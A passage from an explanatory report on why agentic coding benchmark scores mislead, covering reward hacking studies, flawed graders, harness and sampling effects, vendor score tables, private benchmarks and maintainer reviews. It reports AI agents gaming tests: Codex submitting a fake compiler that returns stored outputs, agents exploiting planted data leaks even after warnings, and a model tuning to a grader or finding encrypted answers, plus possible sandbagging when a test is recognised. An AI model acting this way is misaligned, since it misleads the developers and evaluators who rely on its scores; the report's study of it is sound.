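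The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source harness OpenCode with several other models. Over about 2,000 runs, nearly all the agents scored near full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests differed widely. Claude Code's visible score exceeded its held-out score by 43 to 48 points under each of three methods for choosing which draft to develop further, and weaker models had larger gaps.

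Longer programs also had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in length. The figure in the body is 27 points, and it is for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, not for a typical run.

In the most extreme example, Codex had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It submitted a program that compiled nothing and only returned stored outputs for the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the software that chose between drafts used only the visible scores, so it selected the program with the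 stored outputs.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. That term fits the fake compiler better than most of their results. In a more typical case, an agent wrote a database whose features worked alone but failed together, and it passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the others. An honest programmer who couldn't make the features work together would produce the same 65-point gap. The researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap rose by 25. SpecBench is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of long programs than that agents intend to cheat.

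*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a choice. The researchers gave seven agents prediction tasks made from artificial data and told them to get the best score on a public test set. In two kinds of task, a real pattern allowed honest predictions, but some public test cases overlapped with the training data, so an agent could look up values it couldn't have predicted. In the third, the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn. To check whether a gain was real, the researchers used a hidden test set with no such overlaps. In half the runs, the instructions also warned against relying on leaks and duplicates.

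Two language models judged the final solutions and classed an average of 57.1% as reward hacking. A third model, from a company with no agent in the experiment, classed 59.5% that way.

| Agent | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
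| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning lowered the average by about six points, and GPT-5.4 accounts for more than half of that drop. Kimi K2.5's low rate is less impressive than it looks, because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the 79 runs where it logged experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

The first column arguably doesn't show cheating, because the agents were told to raise the public score, and data scientists often use a customer's past records to predict that customer's behaviour. The second column is stronger evidence, since those agents had read the warning. Another model examined the runs that both judges had flagged and found that six of the seven agents had shown awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their flagged runs. Still, the researchers planted the shortcuts, so 57% isn't an estimate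 of how often agents take shortcuts elsewhere. Even within the experiment, the rate was 82.5% on one kind of task and 16.3% on the coin flips.

### A checklist for benchmark makers

Many shortcuts exist because a benchmark's makers overlooked something they could have checked before release. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for makers, based on 17 benchmarks that leading developers used. The checklist covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, which means that a positive grade shows the agent completed the task. It also covers what makers should report when they can't guarantee either.

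The checks are mostly practical. They include storing answers where the agent can't reach them, clearing old data before each task, keeping tool versions the same, and looking into odd results, such as an agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. Their post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports severe issues in eight of the ten. One of the flaws was in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its tasks include requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader counted doing nothing as a correct refusal, so a program that returned empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

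Some flaws lowered scores. OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, relied partly on websites that had since changed, and the post estimates that it understated agents' performance by 28 points. All of these benchmarks date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the count doesn't cover newer ones. But WildClawBench, a 2026 benchmark, gave full marks to an empty submission, which is the same kind of error as the one in τ-bench.

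### The same model in a different set-up

Even when a benchmark has sound tasks and no shortcuts, the harness affects a model's score, as the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard showed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites a leaderboard on which one model's scores differed by nearly 48 points between harnesses. Settings other than the harness may also have differed.

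Controlled experiments have found smaller effects from changing the harness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks, using Claude Code, each model's own harness and OpenCode, with the same tasks, computing environment and resource limits. No model's best score from three attempts changed by more than 0.035. The average of three attempts changed by up to 0.055, for Kimi, but the three models kept the same order throughout. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points. Prasad and colleagues moved two of their agents to another harness and found no significant change in how often the agents took shortcuts.

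These experiments cover few models and tasks, but they suggest that a competent modern harness rarely turns a weak model into a strong one. The harness can easily reverse the order of two models a few points apart, so Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page assigns each score to a model-harness pair.

The harness had a much larger effect on token use than on pass rates. Vats and Golev found that one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as another for each task solved. A benchmark with a tight token limit would therefore favour harnesses that use fewer tokens, even where pass rates without the limit are almost equal.

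An agent's score also depends on the computing resources available to it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. At the strictest level, the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory or processor use, even for a moment. The score was 6 points higher at the most generous level, which had no limit.

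Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because the agent would have failed most of the tasks that had crashed anyway. Beyond that, the extra resources let it use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a standard set of packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory, so the limit affected which approach succeeded. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

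Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads under 3 points unless the developers have published matching set-ups. Terminal-Bench's makers have since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### Sampling error and repeated attempts

Suppose that an agent solves 80% of 500 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the score is

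√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. The interval describes how far the score might move if the benchmark's makers had drawn another 500 tasks of the same kind. With fewer tasks it widens quickly. At 56% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, it is about 12 points either way.

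SWE-bench Verified's tasks are not fully independent. Most come from five projects, and an agent that understands one project well tends to pass many of its tasks. The uncertainty about an agent's performance on other software is therefore larger than the 3.5 points calculated by assuming independence. Comparing two models on the same tasks can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because hard tasks lower both scores, but it requires each model's result on every task.

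An agent's score also varies by chance when it repeats the same tasks. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting, a total of 60,000 task runs. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the models were set to always choose their most probable output. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and a small early difference could lead the agent to a different solution. A developer that ran a benchmark ten times and published only the best score could gain a few points without changing the model.

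Repeated runs also provide two other scores, the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in several attempts and the share that it passes every time. If an agent has a chance p of passing a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, and its chance of passing all five is p⁵.

| Agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study | One attempt | At least once in five | All five |
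|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview is a model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark. If it had a 34.4% chance of passing each task, it would pass about 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because the model passes some tasks almost always and others almost never. Its results vary within five attempts on roughly 37% of tasks.

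Which score matters depends on how the agent will be used. Someone who can easily check the results and try again needs to know how often the agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. So does a safety team asking whether an attacker could get a dangerous result with enough attempts. A company that lets an agent change its customer records unsupervised needs to know how often the agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task.

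The models in that study were well behind the best ones, but newer models' results also vary between runs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sediqin and colleagues found that between 27% and 42% of tasks changed result over five runs, depending on the model. Of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 recorded passes, 21 were on tasks it failed at least once in the five runs. Even these rates are uncertain. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of tasks in one set of repeats and 46% in another, which used the same set-up on a sample of the first set's tasks.

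### Four launches in one week

These effects make it hard to compare the scores that developers publish. In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI launched new models within days of each other, and all four reported results on DeepSWE. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists the scores together, with 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3.

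The version of DeepSWE in these announcements has 113 tasks, according to the software company Vellum. At a score of 74%, sampling error alone is about 8 points either way. The top three scores span 1.7 points, or about two tasks, so they are too close to rank. Even the 8 points by which Fable 5.1 trails Muse Spark could be due to chance, although a task-by-task comparison might settle it.

The four companies also did not run one common experiment. Marie found that Google and Meta had taken their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and that OpenAI's tables repeated whole groups of numbers from Anthropic's. Reusing a published score can be fairer than testing a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers an earlier model, says the company generally used the better of each rival's published score and Meta's own measurement. But Marie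 points out that a developer can tune the set-up for its new model while its rivals' scores come from older or less favourable runs.

AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, shows how misleading it can be to combine scores from different companies' tables. Anthropic's table, which Vellum reproduces, gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%. On Meta's page for *Muse Spark 1.3*, they score 50.3% and 46.7%. The two companies must have used different set-ups, versions or scoring rules. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 49.6% in Meta's table and Fable 5.1 scores 31.4% in Anthropic's, so a reader who combined them would put Muse Spark 18 points ahead. Yet Muse Spark scores slightly below Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Fable 5.1 scores above Opus 5 in Anthropic's.

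Meta's page also shows that the scoring rule can change which model scores higher. On the second version of OSWorld, Opus 5 leads Muse Spark by 68.3% to 66.9% when partly finished tasks get credit, but trails it by 31.4% to 32.0% when only complete successes count.

Runs can also differ in their effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Google says in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that its model may use more tokens to raise performance at higher settings. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 at "max" effort but lists its predecessor at the lower "xhigh" setting, so the rise from 55.0% to 75.4% on DeepSWE reflects both a new model and more effort. Customers couldn't yet buy the "max" version, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, so the 75.4% score was evidence of what Meta could achieve rather than of what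 a buyer would get.

Safeguards can lower a score in the same way. The website gmagazine reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions and available only to approved organisations, scored 60.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7%, so whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead depends on whether one compares the products or the underlying models. With 66 tasks, either difference could be due to chance.

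Outside tests can reduce these problems if the tester uses the same set-up for every model, but their scores can differ from the developer's. IntuitionLabs reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 81.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a run by Vals AI, compared with at least 89.4% in Google's own results. Without details of both set-ups, readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from Google's choices and how much from Vals AI's.

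### Agents that recognise a test

Agents sometimes work out how a test will grade them. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a single program that is good at Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a computer's memory. In the run that Shao and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised how the grader had organised the matches, then designed a program that learned from earlier rounds against the same opponent and tuned it to the grader's exact conditions. The program might do much worse against new opponents or without a memory of past rounds. Prasad and colleagues also cite a 2026 Anthropic report of a model that found a benchmark's encrypted answers, which it could hardly have done without suspecting it was being tested.

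Cases like these don't show how often models recognise tests, but they make a score weaker evidence of how an agent will do ordinary work, because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. It may fit its work to the grader and score too high. It may also hide an ability or act more cautiously than usual, which would lead its developer to underestimate its abilities or the harm it might cause. A run record can show that an agent recognised a test if the agent wrote that down, but an agent may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

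## Tests with private or newly written tasks

Agents can recall or look up the answers to a public benchmark, so some benchmark makers keep their tasks secret or write new ones. An agent can't find the solution to a secret task on GitHub, and a model can't have memorised a task written after its training ended.

A task is new only to models trained before it appeared, so a benchmark that relies on new tasks has to keep replacing them. *SWE-rebench* (2025) presents an automated system that has collected more than 21,000 Python tasks for training agents and keeps supplying recent ones for testing them. Because the test tasks change, scores from different months come from different tests.

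Keeping tasks private or writing new ones does not fix bad grading. A private test can be graded too strictly or too leniently, just as a public one can, and fewer people can notice the problem. A private set of small bug fixes also tests as narrow a range of work as a public set.

Repeated testing can make scores less reliable even when the tasks are private. When a tester runs a company's model over the internet, the tasks pass through computers the tester doesn't control, so someone could keep a copy. Even if nobody does, a developer can test ten equally good versions of a model and release the one with the best score, which inflates the score just as publishing the best of ten runs would. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of two points, the inflation averages about three points.

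### FrontierCode: secret tasks, public code

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, designed FrontierCode to test whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's patch. METR had found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote the first version's 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The tasks come from 36 open-source projects. Models have probably trained on those projects' code, but Cognition doesn't release the tasks.

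Each task has blocking and non-blocking criteria. The blocking ones cover anything that would make a maintainer refuse the patch, and the non-blocking ones cover qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the patch may change, or run the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges style, and another tool adapts the tests so that a correct patch doesn't fail just because it names a function differently.

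In one task, the model has to write a function that prints warnings and use it wherever a C++ program prints one. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program's output is the same either way, so an ordinary test would have passed the patch. But a blocking criterion requires the function for the whole message, because a later change to the function could otherwise send the lines to different places. A criterion like this could easily reflect one maintainer's taste, though here the instructions did require the function for every warning.

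Each task's writer checked the grading by submitting a deliberately wrong solution to see whether it passed and a correct but unusual one to see whether it failed. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as a lower rate of accepting wrong patches and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds. Outsiders can't check either claim without access to the tasks.

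Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and adds work such as security patches and performance improvements. It has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Some new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent fixes a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, so remembering the merged change is less likely to be enough to pass.

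Scores fell for all eight models in Cognition's comparison, but by very different amounts. The last column gives each model's odds of success on version 2.0 divided by its odds on version 1.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These odds are approximate because they treat each score as a chance of success, although FrontierCode gives partial credit.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points | Ratio of odds |
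|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 0.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 0.66 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 0.39 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 0.31 |

If the new tasks were only harder by a fixed amount, every model's odds of success would shrink by about the same factor. If SWE-2's odds had shrunk by the same factor as Opus 5.5's, it would have scored 41%, but it scored 23.9%, so something else must have changed. The new test may require abilities in which the models differ more, such as inferring what a short request leaves out. Or some developers may have tuned their models to the older test, by training on similar tasks or by choosing the model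 version that scored best on it.

Cognition had the best opportunity to tune a model to the tasks, because it made SWE-2 and holds the tasks. SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. But Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which come from companies that don't hold the tasks, lost as much or more. The rest of the order hardly changed, and the weaker models mostly lost the most, as one would expect if the new tasks demanded more of an ability that stronger models have. The uneven drops are therefore weak evidence of tuning.

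Older models could help settle the question. Nobody could have tuned Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 to FrontierCode, because both were finished before Cognition announced it in June. If scores fall much more between the two versions for newer models than for older models with similar scores on version 1.1, tuning becomes the more likely explanation. Cognition's comparison includes none of the older models. A more direct check would be to have the same maintainers write new tasks of the same size and difficulty as those in version 1.1. A model tuned to the old tasks would do worse on the new ones, while other models would score about the same. Scale AI set aside SWE-bench Pro's 12 held-out projects for this kind of check.

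Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* uses scores on "our proprietary benchmark" to promote a model it offers customers. Cognition's own model placed sixth out of eight, which doesn't suggest that the company designed version 2.0 to favor itself. But Cognition still chooses the tasks, runs the models and sells products that compete on the scores.

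### Real-SWE: private code, ten tasks

A model can do well on secret tasks partly because it already knows the public code they involve. SWE-bench Pro helps test for this by including tasks based on companies' private code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the company tasks, while GPT-5 resolved 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale AI considers the lower scores more realistic, but the company tasks may also have been harder.

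For Real-SWE, Specific Labs licensed code that companies use in their products, including an event app with over 200,000 users and a service that processes bank statements. In one task, a billing system has stopped charging tax on its invoices. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers must never be charged tax. The agent has to handle all these cases correctly, file the completed sales with the tax service, and keep issuing invoices when the service rejects an address.

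Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results for eight combinations of model and harness. Each attempted ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 23.8%. On DeepSWE, the public benchmark in these models' launch announcements, Muse Spark had scored highest of the four and Fable 5.1 lowest.

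Fable 5.1's advantage on Real-SWE is only 12 successful runs out of 80, and two tasks could account for all of it. The result is therefore weak evidence that Muse Spark's lead was an artefact of public code.

More runs would not solve this problem. Let B be the variance in pass rates between tasks, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. For n tasks with m runs each, the standard error of the score is

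√(B/n + W/(nm)).

Extra runs shrink only the second term. At Fable 5.1's score of 38.8%, B and W add up to about 0.237. If they are equal, ten tasks with eight runs each give a standard error of 11.6 points. Unlimited runs on the same ten tasks would reduce it only to 10.9 points, while 40 tasks with two runs each, also 80 runs in total, would reduce it to 6.7.

The eight runs give a good estimate of how reliably an agent completes these ten tasks, but a much weaker one of how it would do on other companies' code, which is what a buyer wants to know. Private benchmarks may tend to be small for some time, because licensing code and building working copies of a company's services are presumably expensive.

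### MirrorCode: public programs, hidden tests

Epoch AI and METR launched the MirrorCode benchmark in June 2026. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output. The agent can run the original program, read the documentation and use a set of example tests. Most of the tasks are public, but on average 34% of the tests are hidden. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, so an agent can't succeed by storing the answers to the visible ones.

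To block other shortcuts, Epoch AI gives the agent no internet access and scores its code on a separate system without the original program, so the code can't simply call that program. When the researchers told agents to cheat, none succeeded against the current set-up.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which the benchmark still counts as a failure. Opus 4.7 led the launch results with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

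Models have probably seen most of these programs in training, so they may remember the original code even when the tests are hidden. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did seem to remember. This suggests that memory is not the main reason for success, though it may still help. Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private, but only two of those are among the 15 that count towards the public ranking, which is too few to show whether models do worse on private programs.

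MirrorCode also measures a different skill from FrontierCode. In MirrorCode, an agent can use the original program to answer almost any question about what the new one should do, whereas FrontierCode tests whether an agent can work out what a short request leaves out. A developer choosing an agent for vague everyday requests would therefore learn little from MirrorCode.

### Government tests of Chinese models

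The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a government standards institute, has compared developers' claims with results on its own private benchmark, PortBench. An agent receives a command-line program and must rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The Chinese developer's own results had placed it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months earlier. On CAISI's overall scale, where a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. The developer's claim of parity with Opus 4.6 therefore overstated the model's odds of solving a task by about a factor of three.

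In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined another Chinese model. Its developer had rated it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8, a difference of about three times the standard error.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 48% |
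| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, whose tasks are secret. DeepSeek training its model on the public tasks or similar ones could explain the difference, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and trails it by 17 on PortBench. PortBench seems to measure a somewhat different ability, and it shows wider gaps between models regardless of where they come from.

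The last column is also evidence against secrecy as the main explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of security challenges that CAISI has made public. DeepSeek had not reported a score on this benchmark. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks could therefore explain much of the disagreement, even if none of its scores was contaminated. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results.

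CAISI had not published a detailed description of PortBench when it reported the DeepSeek results, so outsiders could not judge whether the hidden tests were fair. For the July report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services, so any leak of the tasks would more likely help American developers. As a US agency comparing American and Chinese models, CAISI may also have an interest in the outcome. However, it reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own scores to check its set-up, and called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

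### Who holds the tasks: the FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which models can reason and run Python code. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI did not say so in the announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, and got it only ahead of the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark.

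A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought the arrangement to wider attention. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to use them in training. Epoch AI explained in a fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems. Epoch AI was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

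According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was not yet ready.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the company denied using them to guide o3's development. But outsiders could not check that denial, and a company that promises not to train on problems can still use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide which skills to train. OpenAI also had an advantage over its rivals, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with them.

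The holdout set reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. A typical problem takes an expert several hours. Keeping both the questions and the solutions from every developer would protect the test better, although testing a closed model still means sending the questions to computers the tester doesn't control.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its current benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

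### What secrecy costs

FrontierMath also shows how long errors can go unnoticed in a secret benchmark. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The corrections raised scores and left the ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore misled readers more about how capable the models were than about which was best.

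Publishing FrontierMath's tasks would not have guaranteed that its mistakes were found sooner. SWE-bench Verified was public from 2024, but OpenAI's audit of its faults came out only in 2026. Still, because its tasks were public, Aggarwal and Hu could check them without asking permission. FrontierMath's readers had to rely on Epoch AI to find and report its own mistakes, which it did.

Benchmark makers can disclose part of a private test and keep the rest secret. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems and 22 MirrorCode programs, which let outsiders see how the tests work, but outsiders can't reliably estimate the rate of faults in the other tasks from a sample unless it was chosen at random. Benchmark makers could also give an independent auditor access under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the auditor may publish the number of faults. Publishing each model's result on every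 task, without the task itself, would let outsiders calculate error margins and compare models properly, but not check whether the grading was right.

The option with the fewest drawbacks is to publish tasks after a newer version has replaced them. Contamination then matters much less, because developers no longer compete on the old scores. If Cognition released the FrontierCode 1.1 tasks that it has not reused, outsiders could check its claims about grading errors. They could also write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty to find out whether SWE-2's high score on the older version came from tuning.

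## Comparing scores with human work

Secret tasks and sound tests make a benchmark score more trustworthy, but they don't show whether an agent with a higher score does more useful work. Researchers have studied this by asking maintainers to review agents' patches, timing developers at work, comparing benchmark tasks with real jobs, and converting scores into hours of human labour. METR ran most of these studies, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

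### What maintainers would merge

In its study of SWE-bench Verified, METR gave four maintainers 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they usually would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

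METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect taste or changed standards, and METR divides every merge rate by 0.68 to allow for this. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of issues, and maintainers would merge its patches for 25%. The raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 raises the merge rate to 37% and narrows the gap to 23 points. METR's average gaps for the five models are similar, at 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

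The human rate is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. In the example, the adjusted merge rate could be from 31% to 45%.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem. Others fixed it but broke something else, or worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. A developer can tidy verbose code in minutes, but a patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem may reach customers.

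The agents had a single attempt, while the human patches were final versions that had already been through review, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. But METR also made the comparison easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although they would normally require tests.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It had them review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But the sample was small and not random, and Aggarwal and Hu's corrections for overly strict tests would add 7 to 12 percentage points to each leading entry's score. If maintainers would merge a third to a half of the additional patches that pass after these corrections, roughly the share they merged of the patches that originally passed, the raw gap of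 35 points would shrink by about 2 to 6 points and still be large.

The study gives weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points and the standard error rose to 12.1.

### Developers timed with and without AI

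A patch that maintainers would merge can still take more time than it saves, because someone has to describe the task, wait for the agent and check the result. METR measured the net effect in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

As METR (2026) summarises the result, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. According to the same summary, the 16 developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time. The best models of early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so a score near 50% was compatible with no time saving for people who knew their code well. The result describes the tools of that period, but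 it remains a reason to be cautious about trusting people's impressions of their own speed.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the timings alone don't establish that AI saved time.

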